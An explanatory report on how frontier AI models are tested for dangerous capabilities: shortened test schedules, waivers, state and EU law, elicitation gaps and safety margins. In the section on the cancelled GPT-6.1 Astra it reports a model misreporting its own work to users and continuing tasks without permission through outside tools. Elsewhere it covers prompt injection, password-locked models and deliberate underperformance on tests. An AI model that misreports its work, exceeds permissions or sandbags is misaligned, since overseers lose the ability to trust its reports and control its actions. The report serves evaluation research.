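In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before the planned release. Two years earlier, GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The newspaper also reported a complaint that the company had tested near-final versions instead of the ones it released. OpenAI said the two were basically identical, which again substitutes a judgement of similarity for a test.

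A shorter schedule does not prove that the tests were worse, because automation can save time. But automation saves much less time on work that depends on human experts, such as checking failed attempts for mistakes that a better prompt would fix. METR wrote that it had worked on testing o3 for only three weeks before release and that more thorough tests would probably reveal further abilities.

Outside testers are especially vulnerable to tight schedules, because the developer decides when they get the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these testers often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

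A tight schedule also leaves time for fewer attempts at each task. If a model succeeds at a certain attack 20% of the time, testers who make ten attempts will see only failures 11% of the time, and testers who make three will see only failures 51% of the time. Both teams can truthfully say they tested for this attack. A safety report should therefore give the number of working days and attempts, and list any planned tasks that the testers dropped.

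Companies sometimes give testers more time. In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model so that it could run more safety tests, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Late testing is therefore much riskier for an open model, since the developer of a closed one can still add safeguards or withdraw it.

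### Why a waiver depends on a forecast

Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will score 45 on a dangerous task and treats 60 as the dangerous level. The gap of 15 points looks comfortable, so the developer waives the test. Whether this is reasonable depends on how far its predictions usually miss. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, the chance that the model is above the dangerous level is:

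1 − Φ((60 − 45) / σ)

Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution below a point z standard deviations above its average. The dangerous level is 1.5 standard deviations away if the standard deviation is 10, and 3 standard deviations away if it is 5.

| Errors in the prediction | Chance that the model is above 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Normal, standard deviation 5 | 0.1% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 6.7% |
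| Normal, standard deviation 18 | 20% |
| Normal, standard deviation 5, plus a 5% chance of a 30-point jump | 5% |

The third row uses roughly the error that Owen found when predicting individual tasks at ten times the compute. In the last row, the developer's predictions are excellent 95% of the time, and almost all of the risk comes from jumps in the other 5%. This row is more troubling for someone considering a waiver, because the developer's past predictions may not include a jump. A developer with 20 earlier predictions has a 36% chance of having seen none, and would then calculate a risk of 0.1% when the true figure is about 5%.

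The risk from waivers also adds up. If each waiver carries a 6.7% risk that the model is above the dangerous level, and the errors are independent, a developer that grants ten has about a 50% chance that at least one of those models is above it.

Testing takes money and time, so a waiver may sometimes be justified. If a test would reliably prevent the harm, the developer should run it whenever the chance of exceeding the level, multiplied by the cost of the harm, is greater than the cost of the test. The harm would have to cost more than about 15 times as much as the test if that chance is 6.7%, and about 740 times as much if it is 0.1%. Harm on the scale of a biological attack would easily exceed even the higher threshold for a test that takes a few weeks.

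A quick test of the finished model is usually better than waiving testing entirely. Suppose the developer runs a rough version of the tests, whose result is typically off by 5 points, and orders the full tests if the model scores above 50. This will almost certainly catch a model that has jumped to around 75. But about a quarter of ordinary models, whose true scores are near 45, will also go through full testing unnecessarily.

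### Comparing a new model with an old one

Anthropic's current policy does not require the company to publish a new risk analysis for a model unless it is "significantly more capable". This exemption looks a little like a waiver, but it concerns publication, and Anthropic may well still test the model. The policy does not put a number on "significantly", so applying the rule takes judgement as well as a measurement of the new model.

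Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, shows why a model is worth testing even when its capabilities fall between those of two models already tested. It was stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still tested it, by default using the final snapshot, and also looked at trends across earlier snapshots. From these tests, it concluded that the model did not extend the company's most advanced capabilities. A developer seeking a waiver could have assumed the same conclusion and used it to justify skipping the tests.

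The tests also found that, in several settings where the model works as an agent, Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier than Opus 4.7 to manipulate through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. A ranking by general ability would have missed this. Anthropic's safeguards offset this weakness in practice, but a developer that had assumed the newer model was at least as robust might not have checked whether its safeguards were enough.

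A stronger model can also be a poor comparison if fewer people can use it, because a weaker model may still be unsafe to release to everyone. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while anyone could use Opus 4.8. For Opus 4.8, the company therefore had to consider additional routes to harm, including the model undermining research at other AI developers or decisions inside governments.

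The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company that signs it to have independent outside evaluators test a model, unless the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or it cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Similarity depends on comparable benchmark scores and on other characteristics, such as the model's architecture. This exemption is stricter than a waiver based purely on a forecast, because somebody has to run benchmarks on the new model. But the benchmarks may not cover the ability that has jumped. CyberGym, for example, would have been a poor choice for judging similarity, because Mythos Preview looked only moderately better than Opus 4.6 on it.

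A developer that wants to waive a test should put its reasons in writing before release. The document should name the earlier model, predict a score for each dangerous task, compare the developer's past predictions with the results, and describe any differences in tools, computing time or access. Somebody who isn't responsible for the release date should sign it. Writing this down won't make the forecast more accurate, but a developer that can't provide a record of past predictions will learn that it has no basis for the waiver.

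### The model that OpenAI cancelled

The clearest recent example of a test stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it would continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff reports that this was not why OpenAI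 stopped it.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, so the case is poor evidence about whether tests catch sudden gains in ability. It is better evidence against waiving tests for small updates. The version number suggests a small update to a model that OpenAI had just tested and released, and a hurried developer might release such an update without testing it. A general forecast that the model would be somewhat more capable would have been right but would have given no warning of the deception.

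The decision also shows that a company can give up a planned launch because of test results, even while competitors are releasing models. It is harder to judge how firm the bar was. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making it so cautious that it gives up when it meets an obstacle. Commercial pressure can move that line if a company sets it only after seeing the scores, so testers should ask for it to be set beforehand.

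Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend entirely on a company's voluntary process. He added that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, and new tasks aimed at the same behaviour would provide stronger evidence about that model than repeating the old tests. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the cancellation but noted that the published information does not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

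Staff are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test. Anthropic's policy lets them report suspected breaches anonymously, with a choice of recipients, and Anthropic promises to update its board on such reports every quarter. Roughly once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time without judging whether the tests behind it were good.

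### What the law requires

Several laws now deal with the most capable models. Most of them mainly require a company to publish a safety framework and then follow it, although people often describe them all as requiring safety tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of one, they must also publish a report that summarises the assessments they made under the framework and gives the results. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but the law does not name any test, set a minimum time for testing or fix a score that a model must stay below.

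How much SB 53 requires of each company therefore depends on what that company has promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied set thresholds for dangerous abilities and included commitments to test whether models were approaching them. A developer that quietly skipped a promised test could be breaking the law, unless its framework allowed it to waive the test for similar models.

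New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it imposes duties similar to California's on developers above the same revenue level. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Quick reporting helps after a test has missed a danger, but it doesn't make developers run the test.

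Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires more checking. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state. The prospect of an audit gives a company a reason to keep honest records of its tests and waivers. But developers don't have to wait for the yearly audit to release a model, so one that releases a model every two months could release several before an auditor looks at the first.

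Of the four, only the European rules impose a direct legal duty to test. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document this. The article sets no deadline, so the timing comes from the voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

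Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must complete a structured risk assessment for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Before putting a model on the market, they must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report covering the risk assessment and the evaluations. Most of that report stays confidential. Signatories publish a summary when it is needed to reduce risks, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that "similarly safe or safer" models are also exempt from this. The lack of a public report on a new model in Europe therefore doesn't show that the developer skipped the tests, or even that regulators haven't seen the results.

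The exemption from outside evaluation does not remove the developer's own duty under Article 55 to evaluate the model. A company that relied on the exemption would still need results for the new model, and an official could ask to see them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three state laws gives a regulator comparable power to keep an untested model off the market.

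## Allowing for abilities that testers failed to draw out

A developer can run every planned test on the finished model, choose good tasks and still get too low a score, because testers didn't find the best way to use the model. Better techniques can reduce this problem, but testers can never be sure they have found the best one, so they also need to allow for abilities they may have missed.

### Why a measured score can be too low

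Let s(t) be a model's true success rate on a set of tasks when people use technique t, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. Testers try some techniques and report the best result. The full set of possible techniques includes the ones they tried, so:

best s(t) over the techniques tried ≤ best s(t) over all techniques

Trying another elicitation method can raise the best score found but never lower it. The elicitation gap is the best score any method could get minus the best score testers got. Suppose testers get 25% with a plain prompt and 40% with tools, and report 40%. If a user later gets 52% with better scaffolding, the gap was at least 12 points.

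Because the inequality is true by construction, it shows only that every test could have an elicitation gap, not that every test has one. If the testers happened to try the best technique, the two sides are equal and the gap is zero. A gap also does not affect the release decision if both sides are below the dangerous level. But testers cannot confirm that a gap is zero without trying every technique. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance depends so heavily on the prompt and the example tasks that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

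The inequality holds for true success rates, but testers have only estimates. If they try ten prompts that each have a true success rate of 40%, and make 50 attempts with each, the best of the ten will score about 51% on average by luck alone. METR's guidelines avoid this by having testers improve their techniques on one set of tasks and measure the result on another.

"All techniques" also needs a limit, since enough extra training could give almost any model almost any ability. Shah and colleagues point out that there is always some way to improve a score, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. They aim for roughly the effort a motivated attacker would make, but regard the right amount as an open question. The right amount depends on the attacker. A customer can write prompts and connect tools, while a thief who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, so the gap left by the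 same test can be small for the customer and large for the thief.

### Early measurements of the gap

In March 2024, METR published a study of how much more ability it could draw out of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It built agents from the models and gave them 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, writing a small web service or answering a hard science question with the help of a browser. The simplest agent could only run commands and Python code. Others had tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images. The most elaborate agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one scored highest by a second model, which had been trained on 8,947 human ratings. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

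| Agent built on GPT-4 | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Simple agent, before OpenAI's post-training | 5% (±2) |
| Simple agent, June 2023 release | 30% (±6) |
| METR's most elaborate agent, June 2023 release | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training raised scores about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once somebody has competently fine-tuned it to work as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. Testers can also lower a score by accident. Two publicly available agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent when using the same model.

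The first gain is probably overestimated, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training. The second may be underestimated, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service and left out several obvious techniques. Few of the tasks involved dangerous abilities, and METR thought those abilities might have more easy improvements left because OpenAI had probably put less work into them.

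Three months earlier, Davidson and colleagues had reported larger effects, measured by compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would improve performance by the same amount. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques they surveyed and more than twentyfold for some. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, but some techniques multiplied the computation needed to run the model by 100. In one case, a second model rated 100 candidate solutions to each maths problem and selected the best, which allowed a model with 6 billion weights to outperform one with 175 billion.

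Expressing a technique's benefit as equivalent training computation can overstate it. When the researchers fitted a simple trend to the results of Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, they estimated that one combination of techniques was worth 1.2 million times the training computation. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge gain can mean that a technique is powerful, but it can also mean that extra training barely improves scores on that benchmark.

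Different starting points help explain why the two studies' results differ. Many of the gains in the survey came from improving a model that had received little or no post-training, and METR also found a large gain from that starting point. Its 8-point gain, however, came on top of post-training that OpenAI had already done. A tester who receives a finished commercial model is in the same position as METR was then, and should expect the easiest gains to have been made already.

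### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Scaffolding seems to make less difference than it did, at least in programming. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared basic agents with agents using outsiders' best scaffolds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the difference later narrowed. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, or whether the benchmark was nearly saturated and new scaffolds had yet to catch up with new models.

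METR (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI supply for their own models. Neither tool did better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between tools, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40.

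Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a large effect from scaffolds relative to one particular baseline. They note that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline that did not allow the model to use tools. Small differences among good scaffolds are reassuring about those scaffolds, but they are weak evidence about how much a scaffold that nobody has built would help.

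Limits on computing time can still leave test scores well below what a model can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five difficult benchmarks. They let each attempt use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, summarised earlier work when the model's working memory filled up, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose from the largest budget testers usually allow to the study's budget.

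| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
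| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which describes the same line of research, reports a rise of about 25% on them when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

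HealthBench is the closest of the five to a gap of zero, but only for computing time. Letting the models submit more than one answer raised the share of good answers by about 14 points, and nearly all of that came within three submissions. This figure is based on a model's best answer. The models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't recognise the best one would gain less.

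Among the abilities that matter for safety, hacking shows the largest effects of computing time. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

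AISI also measures time horizons, which its later work on hacking defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so a sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. A tester who ran one of these models at the smaller budget would have been more than a year behind on that measure, even with no gap in test coverage and the right version of the model.

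Small budgets have this effect, according to AISI, because longer tasks need more tokens. In hacking and software engineering, a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long takes an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack until it had at least 30 million tokens.

### Getting a better measurement

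METR designed its example protocol so that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within about a month. Elicitation starts with removing refusals. The checklist *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give outside testers, at a minimum, a version of the model trained only to be helpful and run without filters. This is realistic because someone who stole the model could remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning.

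Testers then give the model the best tools they have. METR treats step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way of managing long tasks as the minimum. If several versions of the model or the scaffolding exist, testers should use whichever scores highest, or at least explain why they expect their choice to score highest.

Testers also have to decide what feedback the model gets. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added about 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. An attacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, so a hacking test should provide this feedback. A novice following laboratory instructions may learn of a mistake only weeks later, if at all, so a test that tells the model whether each answer is right would overstate how much the model could help the novice.

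For computing time, the sensible approach is to record the score at several budgets and see whether it is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀2

Here g is the improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the score rises from 38% to 40% over the last doubling, g is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6. The researchers treat anything below 1 as weak growth. All ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking challenges were still above that level at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were too low. A flat curve is less informative than a rising one, because a time limit or poor summarising of earlier work can keep the score flat even when the model could do more.

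Testers can afford large token budgets for many tests. AISI's hacking runs with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would therefore cost around $3,500. Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. This is useful for judging what a criminal gang could afford. But an attacker with a valuable target may spend well beyond that budget, so testers interested in the upper limit of a model's abilities should do the same.

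Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts do not. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Testers without the password could often recover the hidden abilities by fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality examples, even when the examples came from a narrow subject. If they had no examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably. Real elicitation failures may be harder to fix than these artificial ones. Models may also underperform deliberately, although by late 2025 AISI had seen no evidence of a model doing so without being told to.

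Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill as well as reveal an existing one. If a few dozen examples raise the score from 5% to 60%, the model almost certainly had most of the skill already. If the same gain takes 50,000 examples written by experts, the testers may have created the skill. That result is still relevant if an attacker could obtain the weights and similar examples, but it is a poor guide to what a customer could do.

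### Studying the failures

After all this, testers should read the failed attempts. METR divides failures according to how easy they would be to fix:

| Failure | Example | What testers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the end of the instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on practice tasks, then leave any failures in the final test |
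| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it in the final test, or try to fix it on practice tasks and accept what remains |

A spurious failure is one that an attentive person without subject expertise could spot and correct, and it tends to recur in the same form. Low scores on easy tasks also suggest poor elicitation. METR calls this scheme a set of informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this way.

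Suppose a model succeeds in 34 of 100 attempts, and the testers find that 15 of the 66 failures were spurious, caused by faults in the test setup. Counting those 15 as successes gives 49%, which is quick to work out but probably too high. If the testers fix the faults and repeat the 15 attempts, and the model succeeds in six, the score is 40%. Testers who don't have time to repeat the attempts should report 49% rather than 34%, because an attacker would fix the faults.

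Testers are badly placed to judge whether they have drawn out all of a model's abilities. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and recommends having another team try. The first result looks sound if the second team adds only 2 points in a month, but if it adds 15 points in a week, the first result was far too low and the second may be too.

Testers also have to state which attackers' effort they are trying to match. AISI considers how well different attackers could write prompts, judge the answers and pay for computation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this commitment 75% but called for OpenAI to specify the resources it assumes, including the computation available for fine-tuning. Without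 such details, outsiders cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to draw out its abilities. Academic papers often give even less detail. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether the model's reasoning was switched on.

### Setting the safety margin

Suppose the testers have done all this and the model scores 40%, below the 50% that the developer treats as dangerous. But on AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. If the testers have seen 5 points per doubling and think an attacker could use eight times their budget, they should allow for three doublings, or 15 points. The projected score is then 55%, which is above the dangerous level.

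The developer can then no longer rely on the test to rule out danger, although the model may still be safe. The developer can add the safeguards it would use for a dangerous model, or measure more. In this example, the obvious next step is to run the tests with eight times the computing budget. If the model then scores 46%, the testers can drop the allowance for computing time, but they have only 4 points left to cover every technique they haven't tried.

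The result depends heavily on the assumed attacker. If the attacker had only twice the testers' budget, the allowance would be 5 points and the model would pass at 45%. Someone reviewing the decision should ask where the 15-point allowance came from before debating whether 55% is too high.

Testers need a separate allowance for luck. A score of 40% from 100 independent attempts has a standard error of about 5 points. If the testers allow the same 15 points for elicitation, they need a measured score of about 27% or lower to be 95% confident that the projected score is below 50%. Running more attempts reduces the allowance needed for luck but not the one for elicitation.

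Developers can also set the margin in training computation or in months. Anthropic's original sixfold margin in effective compute would cover a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase, but not a twentyfold one. Just before a test was due, the remaining margin might be as little as a factor of 1.5. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gave a larger gain than that on the tasks they suited.

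METR expressed its margin in months when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks 2 hours 42 minutes long, with a plausible range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the trend aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, the estimate would grow to about 6.5 hours, and the top of the range to about 14 hours. This margin has to cover new models as well as better use of the existing one. METR said it could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one from an algorithmic breakthrough.

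A margin can also be too wide. If better elicitation usually adds only 3 points, a developer with a 15-point margin will restrict many harmless models. This is more acceptable if the restriction is a filter that affects a few users than if it is a cancelled release. Developers could use a wide margin for minor restrictions and a narrower one for severe restrictions.

### When a new technique exceeds the margin

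All these margins are based on known techniques. In March 2024, a cautious developer might have doubled METR's gain of 8 points and considered that a generous margin. Later that year, developers began releasing models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. METR's gain came from better prompts, better tools and a way of choosing between actions, so it was a poor basis for predicting how much this kind of training could add.

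Reasoning training changes the weights, so a developer that applies it to its own model has a new model to test. The margin matters when someone else can apply the training, usually because the weights are public or stolen. If customers can reach a model only through an API, the greater worry is a new kind of scaffolding or prompt.

Project Naptime shows that a margin can be much too small. Adding a 15-point margin to GPT-4 Turbo's original score would have given 20%, but Naptime reached 71% on a single attempt. This is weaker evidence for unforeseeable techniques than it looks, because Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to tool use and step-by-step reasoning, which researchers knew about before the original test. Better elicitation might have found much of the gain, and a wider margin would have been a poor substitute.

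Margins based on older models may also be too small for newer ones, since some techniques help only larger models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores with large computing budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. A developer that measured the benefit of extra computation on last year's model should measure it again on the new one.

### Testing again after release

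The usual reply is that a margin only has to last until the developer tests the model again and can act on the result. Suppose a released model scores 30%, the dangerous level is 50%, and ordinary improvements in technique add 1.5 points a month. Tests every three months would show the score rising by about 4.5 points each time, which leaves the developer plenty of time to prepare.

Scheduled retesting handles sudden advances less well. If somebody publishes a technique that raises the model's score by 25 points, the model crosses the dangerous level that day. With tests three months apart, users have the stronger ability for six weeks on average, and for up to three months, before the next test begins. A developer can shorten this gap by also retesting whenever a promising technique appears. To save effort, it can first try the technique only on tasks the model previously failed, since an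 attacker could still use the old technique for the others.

Testers also need to retest when prices fall, even if nobody has invented anything. AISI notes that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford large budgets. If the price fell tenfold, an attacker who could once pay for 10 million tokens per attempt could pay for 100 million, and a test run with 10 million would no longer match the attacker's budget.

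Each retest also shows whether the margin was large enough. METR recommends comparing the performance testers projected with what people later achieved. A developer that allowed 15 points and later saw gains of 4, 6 and 22 would know that its margin had been too small in one case out of three. Three results are too few to set a reliable new margin, but they give the developer a better basis than its original guess.

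Retesting protects people only if the developer can still act on the result. Once the weights are public, the developer can't, so the original margin has to cover every technique that anyone might invent while people still use the model. The developer also has to know about a new technique to retest with it. Researchers publish most of theirs, but a criminal group that finds a better way of using a model has good reason to keep it secret, and the developer may find out only by noticing the attacks.

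## Finding the cause of a surprise after testing

When a dangerous ability turns up in a released model, the developer has to decide how to fix its testing. It might need to test a later version, add a task, or find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. The developer can't tell which fix is needed from the surprise alone, because in each case the model has done something its test results suggested it could not do.

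Investigators first need to know exactly what was running when the ability came to light. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep changing after release, warns that people can easily mistake the effect of an update for an ordinary limitation of the model. To avoid this, developers need records of which snapshot, prompt, safety filter and adapter were active. (An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves.)

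### Three experiments

Investigators should start by rerunning the original test on the released version, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. If the original testers used a variant that almost never refuses, investigators should use such a variant of the released version too. A score well above the reported one suggests that the original testers examined too early a version. But if the model can browse the web, investigators should check that it isn't just looking up answers published since the original test.

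The investigators should then add the task that revealed the ability, still using the original technique. If the model succeeds, the testers lacked only the task. If it fails, or does much worse than it did for the user who found the ability, they should try the user's technique on both the new model and its predecessor.

| Experiment | Result | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun the original test on the released version | The score is clearly higher than reported | The testers examined too early a version |
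| Add the missing task, with the original technique | The model succeeds | Coverage gap |
| Try the new technique on both models | Both gain about the same | Elicitation gap that the old model already had |
| Try the new technique on both models | The new model gains much more | Elicitation gap that grew with the new model |
| Try the new technique on both models | Neither gains | The user had something the investigators lack, or was lucky |

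One surprise can have several causes, so the investigators should run all three experiments even if the first seems to explain it. They should also check whether researchers had published the new technique before the original test. If so, the testers could have used it. If not, only a safety margin could have allowed for it.

Both models may show no gain if the user had special resources. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this an asset gain. Its examples include secret data on software flaws and specialised military hardware. A developer without such resources may be unable to reproduce the result.

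Investigators shouldn't assume that a plausible technique explains the surprise. A larger computing budget often helps with hacking tasks, but *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed one model's success on Cybench.

The two models also need the same scaffolding. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models and found that the choice of scaffold alone could change one model's accuracy by 28 points. Investigators who ran the old and new models in different scaffolds could mistake a difference of that size for progress between the models.

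### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on a hacking task and reports a success rate of 40%. Its smaller predecessor scored 10%. Six months later, somebody publishes a better technique, and investigators try it on both models.

| | Old technique | New technique | Gain from the technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| New model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
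| Gain from the new model | 30 points | 55 points | |

The surprise is 30 points, from the reported 40% to 70%. A rerun of the original test gives 40% again, and that test already included the task, so the whole surprise came through elicitation. Yet the technique adds only 5 points to the old model's score. The other 25 points appear only in the larger model:

(70 − 40) − (15 − 10) = 25

Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on another. It makes any division of the credit partly arbitrary, because the split depends on which change is counted first, and the four scores don't determine which order is right. The score rises by 60 points, from 10% to 70%. If the developer switches models first and then adopts the technique, the model seems to contribute 30 points and the technique 30. In the opposite order, the technique seems to contribute 5 points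 and the model 55.

Now suppose the testers had examined a snapshot that scored 20%, making the surprise 50 points. The rerun on the released version gives 40%, so 20 of those points came from testing too early and 30 from the new elicitation technique. The 20-point share depends on which technique is used to measure it. If the new technique would have raised the snapshot's score only to 25%, the training after that snapshot added 45 points as measured with the new technique.

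Measuring gains in percentage points can make an interaction appear where there is none, because scores have less room to move near 0% or 100%. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compare scaffolds using log-odds, the scale used earlier for the steepness of progress. In this example, the technique multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6 for the old model and 3.5 for the new one, so the interaction remains. If it had multiplied the old model's odds by 3.5 as well, that model would have scored 28%, a gain of 18 points compared with the new model's 30, even though the effect on the odds was the same.

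Investigators also need enough attempts. With 100 independent attempts for each of the four scores, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point interaction runs from about 9 to 41 points. With 25 attempts each, it runs from about −7 to 57, so they cannot rule out that the technique helped both models equally.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Something similar happened with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples that reason step by step. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and compared it with ordinary prompts, whose examples gave only the answers. The table shows the results for three sizes of Google's PaLM.

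| Weights in the model | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | 20.3 |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 |

A tester who tried the technique only on the smallest model would have had good reason to discard it. The researchers found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, which could make their answers worse.

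Models did about as well as with an ordinary prompt when they wrote a row of dots before the answer or gave their reasoning only after it, so the benefit did not come simply from writing more before answering. Larger models seem to have been better at using the intermediate steps. The researchers could not say exactly why, but suspected that several abilities were involved, including arithmetic, understanding the question and staying on topic.

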